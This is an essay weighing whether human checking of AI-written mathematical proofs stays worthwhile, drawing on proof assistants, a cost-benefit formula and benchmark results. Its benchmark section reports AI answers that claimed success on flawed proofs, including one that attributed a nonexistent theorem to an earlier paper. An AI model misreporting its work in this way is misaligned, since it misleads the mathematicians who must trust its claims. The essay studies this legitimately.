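# Does human checking of mathematical proofs keep its value as AI becomes more reliable?

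## Proofs, proof assistants and what a check can do

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from assumptions mathematicians already accept. A proved statement is a theorem, and other people may build on it without proving it again. Because many later results can depend on one theorem, mathematicians have long had other people read a proof before they rely on it. Human verification means a person reading a proof to judge whether it establishes the theorem claimed. The work is slow, and only a few people may be qualified to check a specialised result.

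AI systems now write proofs of research-level theorems, including some that were famous open problems, and computer programs can check a proof step by step if it is written in a suitable language. Whether people should keep checking AI-written proofs as the systems make fewer mistakes depends on what the check is for and what kind of proof it is.

### Informal and formal proofs

The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. They are written in ordinary mathematical prose and leave routine steps to the reader. The chapter *Number Theory* in the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* gives a standard example, a short proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose that √2 = a/b, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a is even and can be written as 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², hence b² = 2c², so b is even too. This contradicts the assumption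 that the fraction was in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

This proof has gaps that a trained reader fills without noticing, and most readers would call it complete. The equation a² = 2b² shows only that a² is even. To conclude that a is even, the reader also needs the fact that the square of an odd number is odd: (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The proof also assumes that every fraction can be written in lowest terms.

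A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to publish a paper in that form.

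Modern software makes formal proofs manageable. A short tutorial, *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), carries out the main argument in about ten lines of code, following the same route as the prose proof. The code uses a separate, named lemma to get from "a² is even" to "a is even", and it calls a routine to do the algebra where the prose rearranges an equation. The final contradiction uses another lemma, that two numbers with a common divisor greater than 1 are not in lowest terms, and the code has to include a proof that 2 is greater than 1.

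The formal statement is the theorem as written in the software's language, and there is usually more than one way to write it. The tutorial's version is that no two whole numbers without a common factor satisfy n² = 2m². A worked example from the research group Trustworthy Systems, in different software, uses real numbers instead. It proves that the square root of any prime number is irrational, with √2 as a special case, and it needs an explicit conversion of natural numbers into real numbers that no textbook would mention. Mathematicians would accept either version as the irrationality of √2, but that is a human judgement about meaning and is not part of either proof.

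### What a referee does

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, the editor sends it to one or more specialist referees. They advise on whether the result is new and worth publishing, and they read the argument to see whether it holds. They cannot just check each step, because papers leave many steps out. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as having gaps and tacit assumptions, relying on the community's background knowledge, and quite often containing small mistakes. A referee fills the gaps from experience and spends the most time where the argument looks likely to fail.

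The best-known success of this method concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to the history in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it, first alone and then with a former student, Richard Taylor, and published a correct 129-page proof in 1995.

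Very long proofs are hard for human referees to check. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Hales, one of the two people who proved it in 1998, recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that a panel of twelve referees gave up on checking the proof because they were exhausted.

### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

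A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant.

The user of a proof assistant types a formal statement and then a series of commands, such as "finish this by arithmetic". The software expands each command into elementary logical steps, which a small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects. Most of the software can therefore contain mistakes without doing damage, because the kernel will reject the invalid steps that, for example, a faulty arithmetic routine produces. People mainly have to trust the kernel, which is easier to inspect than the whole program because it is short. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal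 proof of the Kepler conjecture* that HOL Light, the proof assistant they used most, has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines of code.

Kernels are still software and can contain soundness bugs, which let a proof assistant accept a false theorem. Programmers found a few in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the usual precaution is to export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels for this purpose. Checking for extra assumptions takes less effort, because Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends. For the √2 proof it lists three, all standard.

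Lean users share a library, Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems they can cite instead of starting each proof from the axioms. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. Human experts review what goes in, so Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, treats Mathlib's definitions as trustworthy in a way that freshly generated code is not. The review matters because if the library defined "prime" incorrectly, a theorem proved using that definition would not be about prime numbers.

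### From twenty work-years to eleven days

For decades people wrote formal proofs by hand, and the labour involved kept them rare. Hales announced a project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture in January 2003, out of frustration with the refereeing, and an international team finished it in 2014. The project produced about half a million lines of code and, by Hales's estimate, took 20 work-years.

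Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal proofs into formal ones. Hales notes that when the company Math Inc. autoformalized the prime number theorem in September 2025, people still had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck. Results were uneven well into 2026. In May, Meta tried to formalize 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. In September, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of its model Claude worked together on the proof, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. By November, Quanta Magazine reports, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

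The two projects are not quite comparable. The twenty work-years measure human labour, while the 11 days are elapsed time for many agents running in parallel. The Kepler team was also working from a new proof that lacked the usual approval from referees, and it rewrote much of the mathematics as it went. Claude started from Mathlib and followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that had been in print for years. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. In calendar time, the Kepler project took about eleven years and Claude took 11 days, even though the proof Claude followed draws on far more advanced mathematics.

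AI's ability to find new proofs has grown just as fast. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, models solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had set as a test. In May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, together with a formal proof. In October it released 722 manuscripts, a little under half of them with Lean code. Proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing and of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most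 important open problem in their subject. Many of these AI solutions come with proofs that a computer has checked.

### Three benefits of a check

A person who reads Wiles's proof carefully may find a mistake in it. The reader also confirms that the argument, if sound, proves Fermat's Last Theorem and not a weaker statement, and learns something about why the theorem is true. Reading an informal proof provides all three benefits together, so there was little reason to distinguish them when only people could check proofs, but machine checking separates them.

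When people talk about the benefit of checking, they usually mean that it catches errors in the argument, as the question to Wiles did in 1993. For a formal proof, the kernel does this instead, and it checks every step, including those a referee would skip.

A flawless proof may still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose that someone formalizing the irrationality of √2 wrote by accident that no two *odd* numbers satisfy n² = 2m². The statement is true and the proof takes one line, since the left side is odd and the right side even. The kernel would accept it, but the proof does not show that √2 is irrational, because it leaves out every fraction with an even number in it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns users that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is what its author meant. Somebody therefore has to carry out a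 statement audit, a human check that the formal statement and its definitions express the informal theorem. Hales and colleagues included the question "did the right theorem get formalized?" in their instructions for auditing the Kepler proof.

Understanding here means being able to say why a theorem holds and to use the argument elsewhere. Being told only that the theorem is true, even by a trustworthy source, doesn't provide this. Someone who has followed the proof about √2 can see that it also works for √3, with "divisible by 3" in place of "even". They can also see why it fails for √4, which is 2. From a² = 4b² it follows that a is even, but not that a is divisible by 4, so there is no contradiction.

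The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can now be checked before mathematicians understand it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Mathematicians usually need months to check a result of this importance, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched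 it exactly. Work explaining the proof's new ideas was still to come, and the Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to it.

Digestion is the work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a result after someone has proved it. It can lag far behind verification. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is correct, because it has a formal proof, but they find the accompanying prose mostly incomprehensible. Fermat's Last Theorem was not seriously in doubt, so they argue that the value of its formal proof must lie in what people can do with the result beyond knowing that it is correct.

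A human check of a proof can catch errors, confirm the theorem and bring understanding. Whether people should keep checking AI proofs is therefore a separate question for each benefit. Which of these benefits will shrink if the reliability of AI systems keeps rising for both informal and formal proofs? From here on, reliability means the share of a prover's or checker's verdicts that are right on a stated kind of problem.

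## The argument that checking loses value

The argument that human checking will lose its value has four premises:

1. People check proofs to catch errors.
2. AI systems make errors less and less often.
3. Human checkers do not improve at the same rate.
4. Experts' time stays costly.

If all four are true, an hour of checking catches fewer errors every year but takes as much effort as before, so checking eventually stops being worth the effort. The argument is about a trend, so someone who accepts it can still think that human checking was worthwhile in the past, or even that it is worthwhile today.

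### Who has made the argument

The closest published version of this argument is Chenyang An's blog post *Forward looking*, which predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will both write and verify research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. The prediction covers only informal proofs. An points out that AI checkers can check a proof many times at low cost, while human reviewers are "sparse, slow, and inconsistent on long technical arguments". An writes that if AI systems also become better at finding subtle errors, human verification "becomes optional for a large fraction of advanced proof workflows". The post lists what would refute the prediction, including AI checkers that fail on long or unfamiliar proofs.

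Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist now at Math Inc., reaches a similar conclusion from work on formal proofs. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and that mathematicians would move from solving puzzles to posing questions and guiding the system. More recently, he told Science News, for *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, that the problem-solving part of mathematics "will basically vanish". The hosts of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, who interviewed him for *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), describe his aim as proofs "guaranteed correct without anyone having to read them". If a kernel checks the proof and the formal statement is audited, that guarantee does not depend on how reliable the AI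 is. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) expected a milder change. According to the blog, few qualified referees are willing to check long, specialised proofs carefully, and if software did this, referees could concentrate on whether a paper deserves publication.

The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He was willing to give up more. At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, he said that he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one, so be it (Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*). A priest in this picture passes on and interprets the oracle's answers but does not test them. The proof arrived fourteen months later. He was describing what he would trade for an answer, and did not argue that checking had become useless.

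The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts part of the argument. In *Math after AI*, on Windows on Theory, Barak expects that people will not always follow every step of a proof, just as nobody today checks that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly. But Barak also expects people to keep up with AI's discoveries by finding better abstractions, and thinks it would be unwise to remove people from research.

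The premises about cost also appear in economics. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and the scarcity of experts drive up the cost of verifying the result. For some tasks, verification then becomes "economically unviable even if technically possible". The paper treats this as a danger because people will use unverified work anyway and hidden risks will build up. Showing that a check is a waste therefore requires knowing what losses it would prevent as well as how much it costs.

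### What a check is worth

Let p be the probability that a proof contains a serious error, and let d be the detection rate, the share of such errors that a checker finds. Let L be the loss that finding an error averts, and c the cost of the check. A check averts the loss only if the proof is wrong and the checker notices, which happens with probability pd. It costs c every time. On average, then, a check is worth

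pdL − c

and it breaks even when p = c/(dL).

Suppose a check takes an expert a 40-hour week, experts find 80% of serious errors, and each error they find saves other people 2,000 hours, about a year's work, of building on a false result. Then dL is 1,600 hours and the break-even point is 40/1,600, or 2.5%. If 30% of a system's proofs are wrong, a check saves 480 hours on average and takes 40, for a net gain of 440 hours. If 0.4% are wrong, it saves 6.4 hours on average and takes 40, for a net loss of about 34 hours.

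Factories have used this reasoning for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage done by one defective part. Otherwise it should inspect none. This is the break-even formula with a perfect inspector. In Deming's example, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix, so the break-even point was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so testing them all wasted nearly $18 on every television.

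Deming's rule depends on L, the cost of letting a defective part through. Baudin (2017) objects in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that this cost is mostly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. L is at least as hard to estimate for a theorem, because the harm from an error can range from almost nothing, if nobody uses the paper, to years of wasted work, if many other papers rely on the result.

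The formula also shows that the argument does not depend on human checkers failing to improve. Even perfect checkers, with d = 1, would only break even at an error rate of 2%, and below that their work would cost more than it saved. The comparison between people and machines still matters, because an AI checker can read the proof first. Suppose that 10% of a system's proofs are wrong and that a cheap AI checker catches nine in ten of the errors. Out of every 100 proofs, it rejects nine of the ten bad ones, leaving one bad proof among the remaining 91, an error rate of 1.1%. Human checking was well worth its cost at 10% but is not at 1.1%, even though the system that writes the proofs has not improved. The errors that get past the AI may also be harder for people to find, which would lower d.

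Some kinds of proof take much less time to check than others. In July 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a map built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Anyone who knows some calculus can confirm this by direct calculation. If that takes an hour, the break-even point falls to about 0.06%.

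Long arguments are much harder to check. The mathematician Najib Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that, in his experience, an AI can surround a single mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding it takes expertise. Checking by hand may get harder still. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will let software do the tedious calculations they used to arrange carefully so that people could verify them.

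The loss from an error could shrink too. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) compares the value of proofs now to the price of gold after the invention of alchemy. A gap in the proof of a true theorem does little harm if an AI can replace the proof overnight, but people who have built on a false theorem still lose their work.

Checkers may also become less alert as errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, such as looking for a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a bag. When experimenters made the targets rare, the share that people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% or more, and professionals behaved much like novices. If d fell similarly for proofs, from 0.8 to 0.6, the break-even point would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%, and checking would stop being worthwhile sooner. But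 reading a proof is not much like searching an image. Also, in several of the experiments, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and referees seldom find that out.

### False alarms

Checkers sometimes reject sound proofs because they misread a step or do not know a standard fact. Suppose a checker rejects 80% of wrong proofs and 2% of sound ones. If 30% of proofs are wrong, then out of 1,000 proofs the checker rejects 240 of the 300 wrong ones and 14 of the 700 sound ones, so about 94% of the rejections are correct.

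Now suppose that only 0.1% of proofs are wrong. Out of 100,000 proofs, the checker rejects 80 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones, so a rejection is right about 4% of the time. The checker is just as skilled as before, but there are now so few bad proofs that nearly all the rejections are of good ones. A journal that discarded every rejected proof would throw away about 25 good proofs for each bad one.

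Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Unlike a blood test, though, a referee who rejects a proof usually points to a specific step, and the author can often settle the matter by explaining it. If each false alarm took ten hours to clear up, false alarms would add only about 12 minutes to the average check. They do much more harm when people take a rejection as final. A second opinion helps. If another checker with the same error rates independently rejects the proof, the probability that the proof is wrong rises from 4% to about 62%.

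Language models still miss many errors and report some that do not exist, according to a feature in Nature. If AI checkers keep reporting false errors while the provers improve, most of their objections will be mistaken, and somebody will have to decide which ones to take seriously.

### More papers, with fewer errors in each

The number of errors in the literature can rise even as papers become more reliable. If mathematicians publish 1,000 papers and 5% are wrong, there are 50 wrong papers. If they publish 100,000 and 0.1% are wrong, there are 100.

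Growth on that scale is now plausible. In May 2026 the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, guessed that within six to twelve months any doctoral student in mathematics could produce an acceptable thesis in a week, and that senior academics would raise their output a hundredfold. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on a single day. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call that release "industrial pollution". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it. They now warn that human attention is finite and will not keep up with the work of separating good results from bad ones. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, concludes that human verification becomes "more important, not less" as proofs become easier to produce.

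By the formula, however, the number of papers does not affect whether any one of them is worth checking. Checking all 100,000 papers at 40 hours each would take 4 million hours, or 2,000 years of full-time work. It would find 80 of the 100 errors and save 160,000 hours, a twenty-fifth of the time spent checking. The rise in volume is a good reason to check selectively. At an error rate of 0.1%, a proof is worth checking if an error in it would waste more than 50,000 hours of other people's work, and only a minority of theorems meet that standard.

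The number theorist Alex Kontorovich rejects relying on unchecked papers at all. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), he imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. Raising the accuracy to 99.999% would not change his mind, since he thinks any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. He would much prefer an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof.

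Kontorovich and the supporters of the devaluation argument agree that checking everything would take more time than it saves. With the figures used here, checking one day's papers would take 4,000 hours and save 1,600. Supporters of the argument would therefore use the papers unchecked, whereas Kontorovich would not use them. His standard seems too strict, because mathematicians already build on a published literature that, as he accepts, contains more errors than his imaginary AI would make. He replies that readers can judge how far to trust a human author, for example from the quality of the writing and the handling of special cases, whereas 100 papers from one AI all look equally plausible. This is a real difficulty for selective checking. Readers could still pick out the papers where an error would do the most damage, but to choose well they would also need to know which papers are likely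 to be wrong.

### Results that rest on one another

A small error rate matters more when one result depends on many others. Kontorovich calculates that if an argument has 1,000 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance is still only 37%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, one would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

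The same calculation applies to a theory that depends on 1,000 separate theorems. If people checked them all and found and repaired 80% of the errors, the chance that every theorem was sound would rise from 37% to 82%. This would take 40,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's work, which might be reasonable for a theory that thousands of people use.

Dependence between results increases L in the formula. An error in a theorem that many people rely on wastes all of their work, so L might be 200,000 hours instead of 2,000. The break-even point then falls from 2.5% to 0.025%, and checking such a theorem stays worthwhile long after routine checking does not. This postpones the devaluation argument's conclusion for important theorems but does not refute it, because error rates could fall below 0.025% too. The 37% figure also overstates the problem, because many errors in proofs are repairable,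 as the gap in Wiles's proof was, and a theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty.

### Errors that many proofs share

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors from a single AI system may well be correlated. A model that gets a condition in a standard theorem wrong could make the same mistake in every paper that uses the theorem. For a given error rate, correlation makes it more likely that a whole set of results is sound. In the extreme case, where 1,000 results are either all right or all wrong, an error rate of 0.1% leaves a 99.9% chance that they are all right, compared with 37% if errors are independent, and a 0.1% chance that they are all wrong.

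Shared errors are a stronger objection to AI checkers. An's argument relies on many independent checking passes. If one pass misses 10% of errors, three independent passes miss 0.1%, but three passes that miss the same errors still miss 10%. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find errors in promising AI arguments, then reads the arguments critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. A human checker who finds fewer errors than an AI may therefore still be useful if the human finds errors the AI misses. It is uncertain how many such errors humans would find, since mathematicians and models learn from the same books and papers and can pick up the same mistakes.

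Shared errors also make it more useful to check a random sample. A reader who finds one misquoted theorem can search for every other proof that misquotes it, so one check may expose hundreds of errors. Sampling also shows whether a system is still as reliable as people believe. Idrissi accepts that mathematicians should change their habits if AI systems prove more reliable than people at some task, but asks how anyone would know that the systems had stayed reliable if everyone stopped checking. An update or a new subject could change a system's error rate. SPC for Excel explains that under Deming's rule, too, a company that has given up routine inspection should still inspect enough parts to know that its supplier's process is stable. Baudin adds that when a supplier has sent only three bad parts in a million, one more bad part is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, and the company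 should inspect everything until it finds the cause.

The number of proofs experts need to sample does not have to grow with the number the system writes. If experts would catch 80% of errors and they find none in 150 randomly chosen proofs, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%. This takes 6,000 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 proofs and 150,000 hours. The devaluation argument depends on evidence that errors are rare, and the rarer they are, the more checking it takes to produce that evidence.

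### Is catching errors the whole point?

The formula is based on the assumption that people check proofs only to catch errors. When a mathematician spends a week checking a proof that turns out to be correct, those 40 hours count as a loss, whatever the mathematician learned.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that mathematics is valuable partly because it discovers truths, whether or not people can understand them, and that people who agree should welcome AI's ability to "generate and confirm mathematical truths". The essay itself argues that mathematicians should wait for an explanation before they accept a result. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that people can check that the counterexample is correct, but that current models provide the "how" without the "why".

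*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that if correctness is enough to make a proof valuable as knowledge, a machine that reliably produces correct proofs produces that value, but that otherwise it is much less clear what such a machine achieves. In the formula, anything a reader gains from a sound proof adds a benefit, b, so a check is worth pdL + b − c. As AI systems become more reliable, pdL shrinks towards zero, but b does not have to.

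## How reliable AI provers and human checkers are

Whether human checking is worth the effort depends largely on how often AI-written proofs contain serious errors and how many of those errors readers catch. Mathematicians have begun to measure how often AI systems make mistakes, though only on small sets of problems, and they know less about how well people check proofs.

Announcements of AI results usually give a solve rate, the share of problems for which a system found a correct proof. Someone deciding whether to trust a proof needs the error rate, the share of the system's offered proofs that are wrong. A system that tries 100 problems and offers ten proofs, nine of them correct, has a solve rate of 9% and an error rate of 10%.

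### Tests with expert graders

At the start of 2026, most of the proofs that AI systems offered for open problems were wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions. An AI checker filtered the answers, and mathematicians graded 200 of those it let through. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a trivial reading of the question that Erdős cannot have meant, leaving 13 that answered the intended question.

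In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) started the *First Proof* project by publishing ten questions from their own mathematical research and keeping the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, with any amount of human help, and the organizers did not grade the results, so this batch produced no error rate. But OpenAI's attempt showed that developers can misjudge their own systems. The company at first thought its model's answer to one question was probably right, and accepted that it was wrong only after the official comments came out.

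The second batch, in June, was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of them. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work.

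About 30 specialists refereed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each answer, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four grades. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

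Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. That figure combines four systems, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, and no single system did as well:

| System | Answers graded | Passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

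Seventeen answers passed, five of them as essentially flawless, and 22 (56%) failed. In at least four of the failed answers, the AI openly admitted that the answer was incomplete, which does a reader little harm, but in others it claimed success. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, the same model used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate.

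The October results were far better. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now running mainly on newer models, solved nine of ten new problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven for a total of $36. Every answer from a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, contained major errors. This time the organizers deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave problems unanswered when they had no proof. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, did so on some problems.

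*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring changed. ProofCouncil also lost one answer in June to a technical fault. Even so, an improvement from six to nine in four months supports the premise that AI provers are becoming more reliable.

AI provers are still much weaker on some kinds of problem than on others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on 68 unsolved conjectures. The model settled two with one attempt at each and a fixed budget, and five with more attempts and larger budgets. It proved one conjecture in all four attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. These results show that a score on one set of problems predicts little about the score on another. They are solve rates, so they do not measure how often the model would offer a wrong proof.

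### The OpenAI manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, is a much larger sample, but nobody designed it as a test. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372. If all of those solutions are correct, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

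Outsiders saw only the results that OpenAI chose to publish, so the release is evidence about the model and OpenAI's filtering together. Someone who used the same model without the filter might see many more wrong proofs. Two months earlier, Tao (2026) had complained in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

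OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they call normal in frontier mathematics. On 12 November, Xena still put the number of retractions at three and noted that none of the three papers had come with Lean code.

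Closer checking has turned up more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%. The share with fatal errors is at least this high, because the count leaves out errors nobody has found yet. If mathematicians have carefully read a share r of the manuscripts and catch a share d of the fatal errors in what they read, an error rate of p leads to about 722 × p × r × d discoveries. Three discoveries would imply an error rate of about 1% if mathematicians had read half the manuscripts and caught 80% of the fatal errors in them, or about 5% if they had read only a tenth and caught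 the same share.

Nobody has published a figure for r, and it is probably small. The manuscripts can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations, so Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited volunteers to rewrite them. Tao describes another backlog, of dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website for Erdős's problems. Many of them are probably correct, but he says that in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them. Some submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proofs.

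The three withdrawals are also a weak basis for any estimate because they all came from one sign error. Adding the 14 repaired proofs raises the share with known errors to 2.4%, which is the better figure for someone who wants to use a proof's argument and not just cite its conclusion.

Two independent groups of readers could produce a better estimate. Suppose one group finds 20 errors in a set of papers and the other finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's errors, so it probably finds about half of all errors. That means the papers contain about 30 errors, of which the two groups together have found 25. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It underestimates the total if both groups tend to overlook the same errors.

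### How well people check proofs

Mathematicians do not always agree on whether a proof is valid, even when it is short. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The verdicts split, and applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did. Most who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out, rather than that they had simply overlooked a mistake. When standards differ in this way, there is no agreed right answer against which to score a checker.

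The First Proof referees disagreed too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses their June reports to build a test for AI checkers. It leaves out one system whose proofs were full of errors, and of the remaining 29 answers it keeps only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreement was minor. Both referees of one answer thought the mathematics was correct, but one wanted clearer wording. In another case, the referees debated whether to reject a proof with a major gap or ask for major revisions, and spent a lot of time trying to fill the gap themselves.

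For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters. The editors valued peer review for adding some certainty, but did not believe that it guarantees correctness. Referees sometimes disagreed about whether an argument had a substantial gap. Mathematicians gained much of their confidence in a result later, after other people had used it without finding problems.

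Mathematicians can study a proof and build on it for years without noticing an error. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, recalled that several groups had studied one of his papers in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their work without noticing that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He found the mistake around 2000, while lecturing on the paper to an audience that included Pierre Deligne, who was checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

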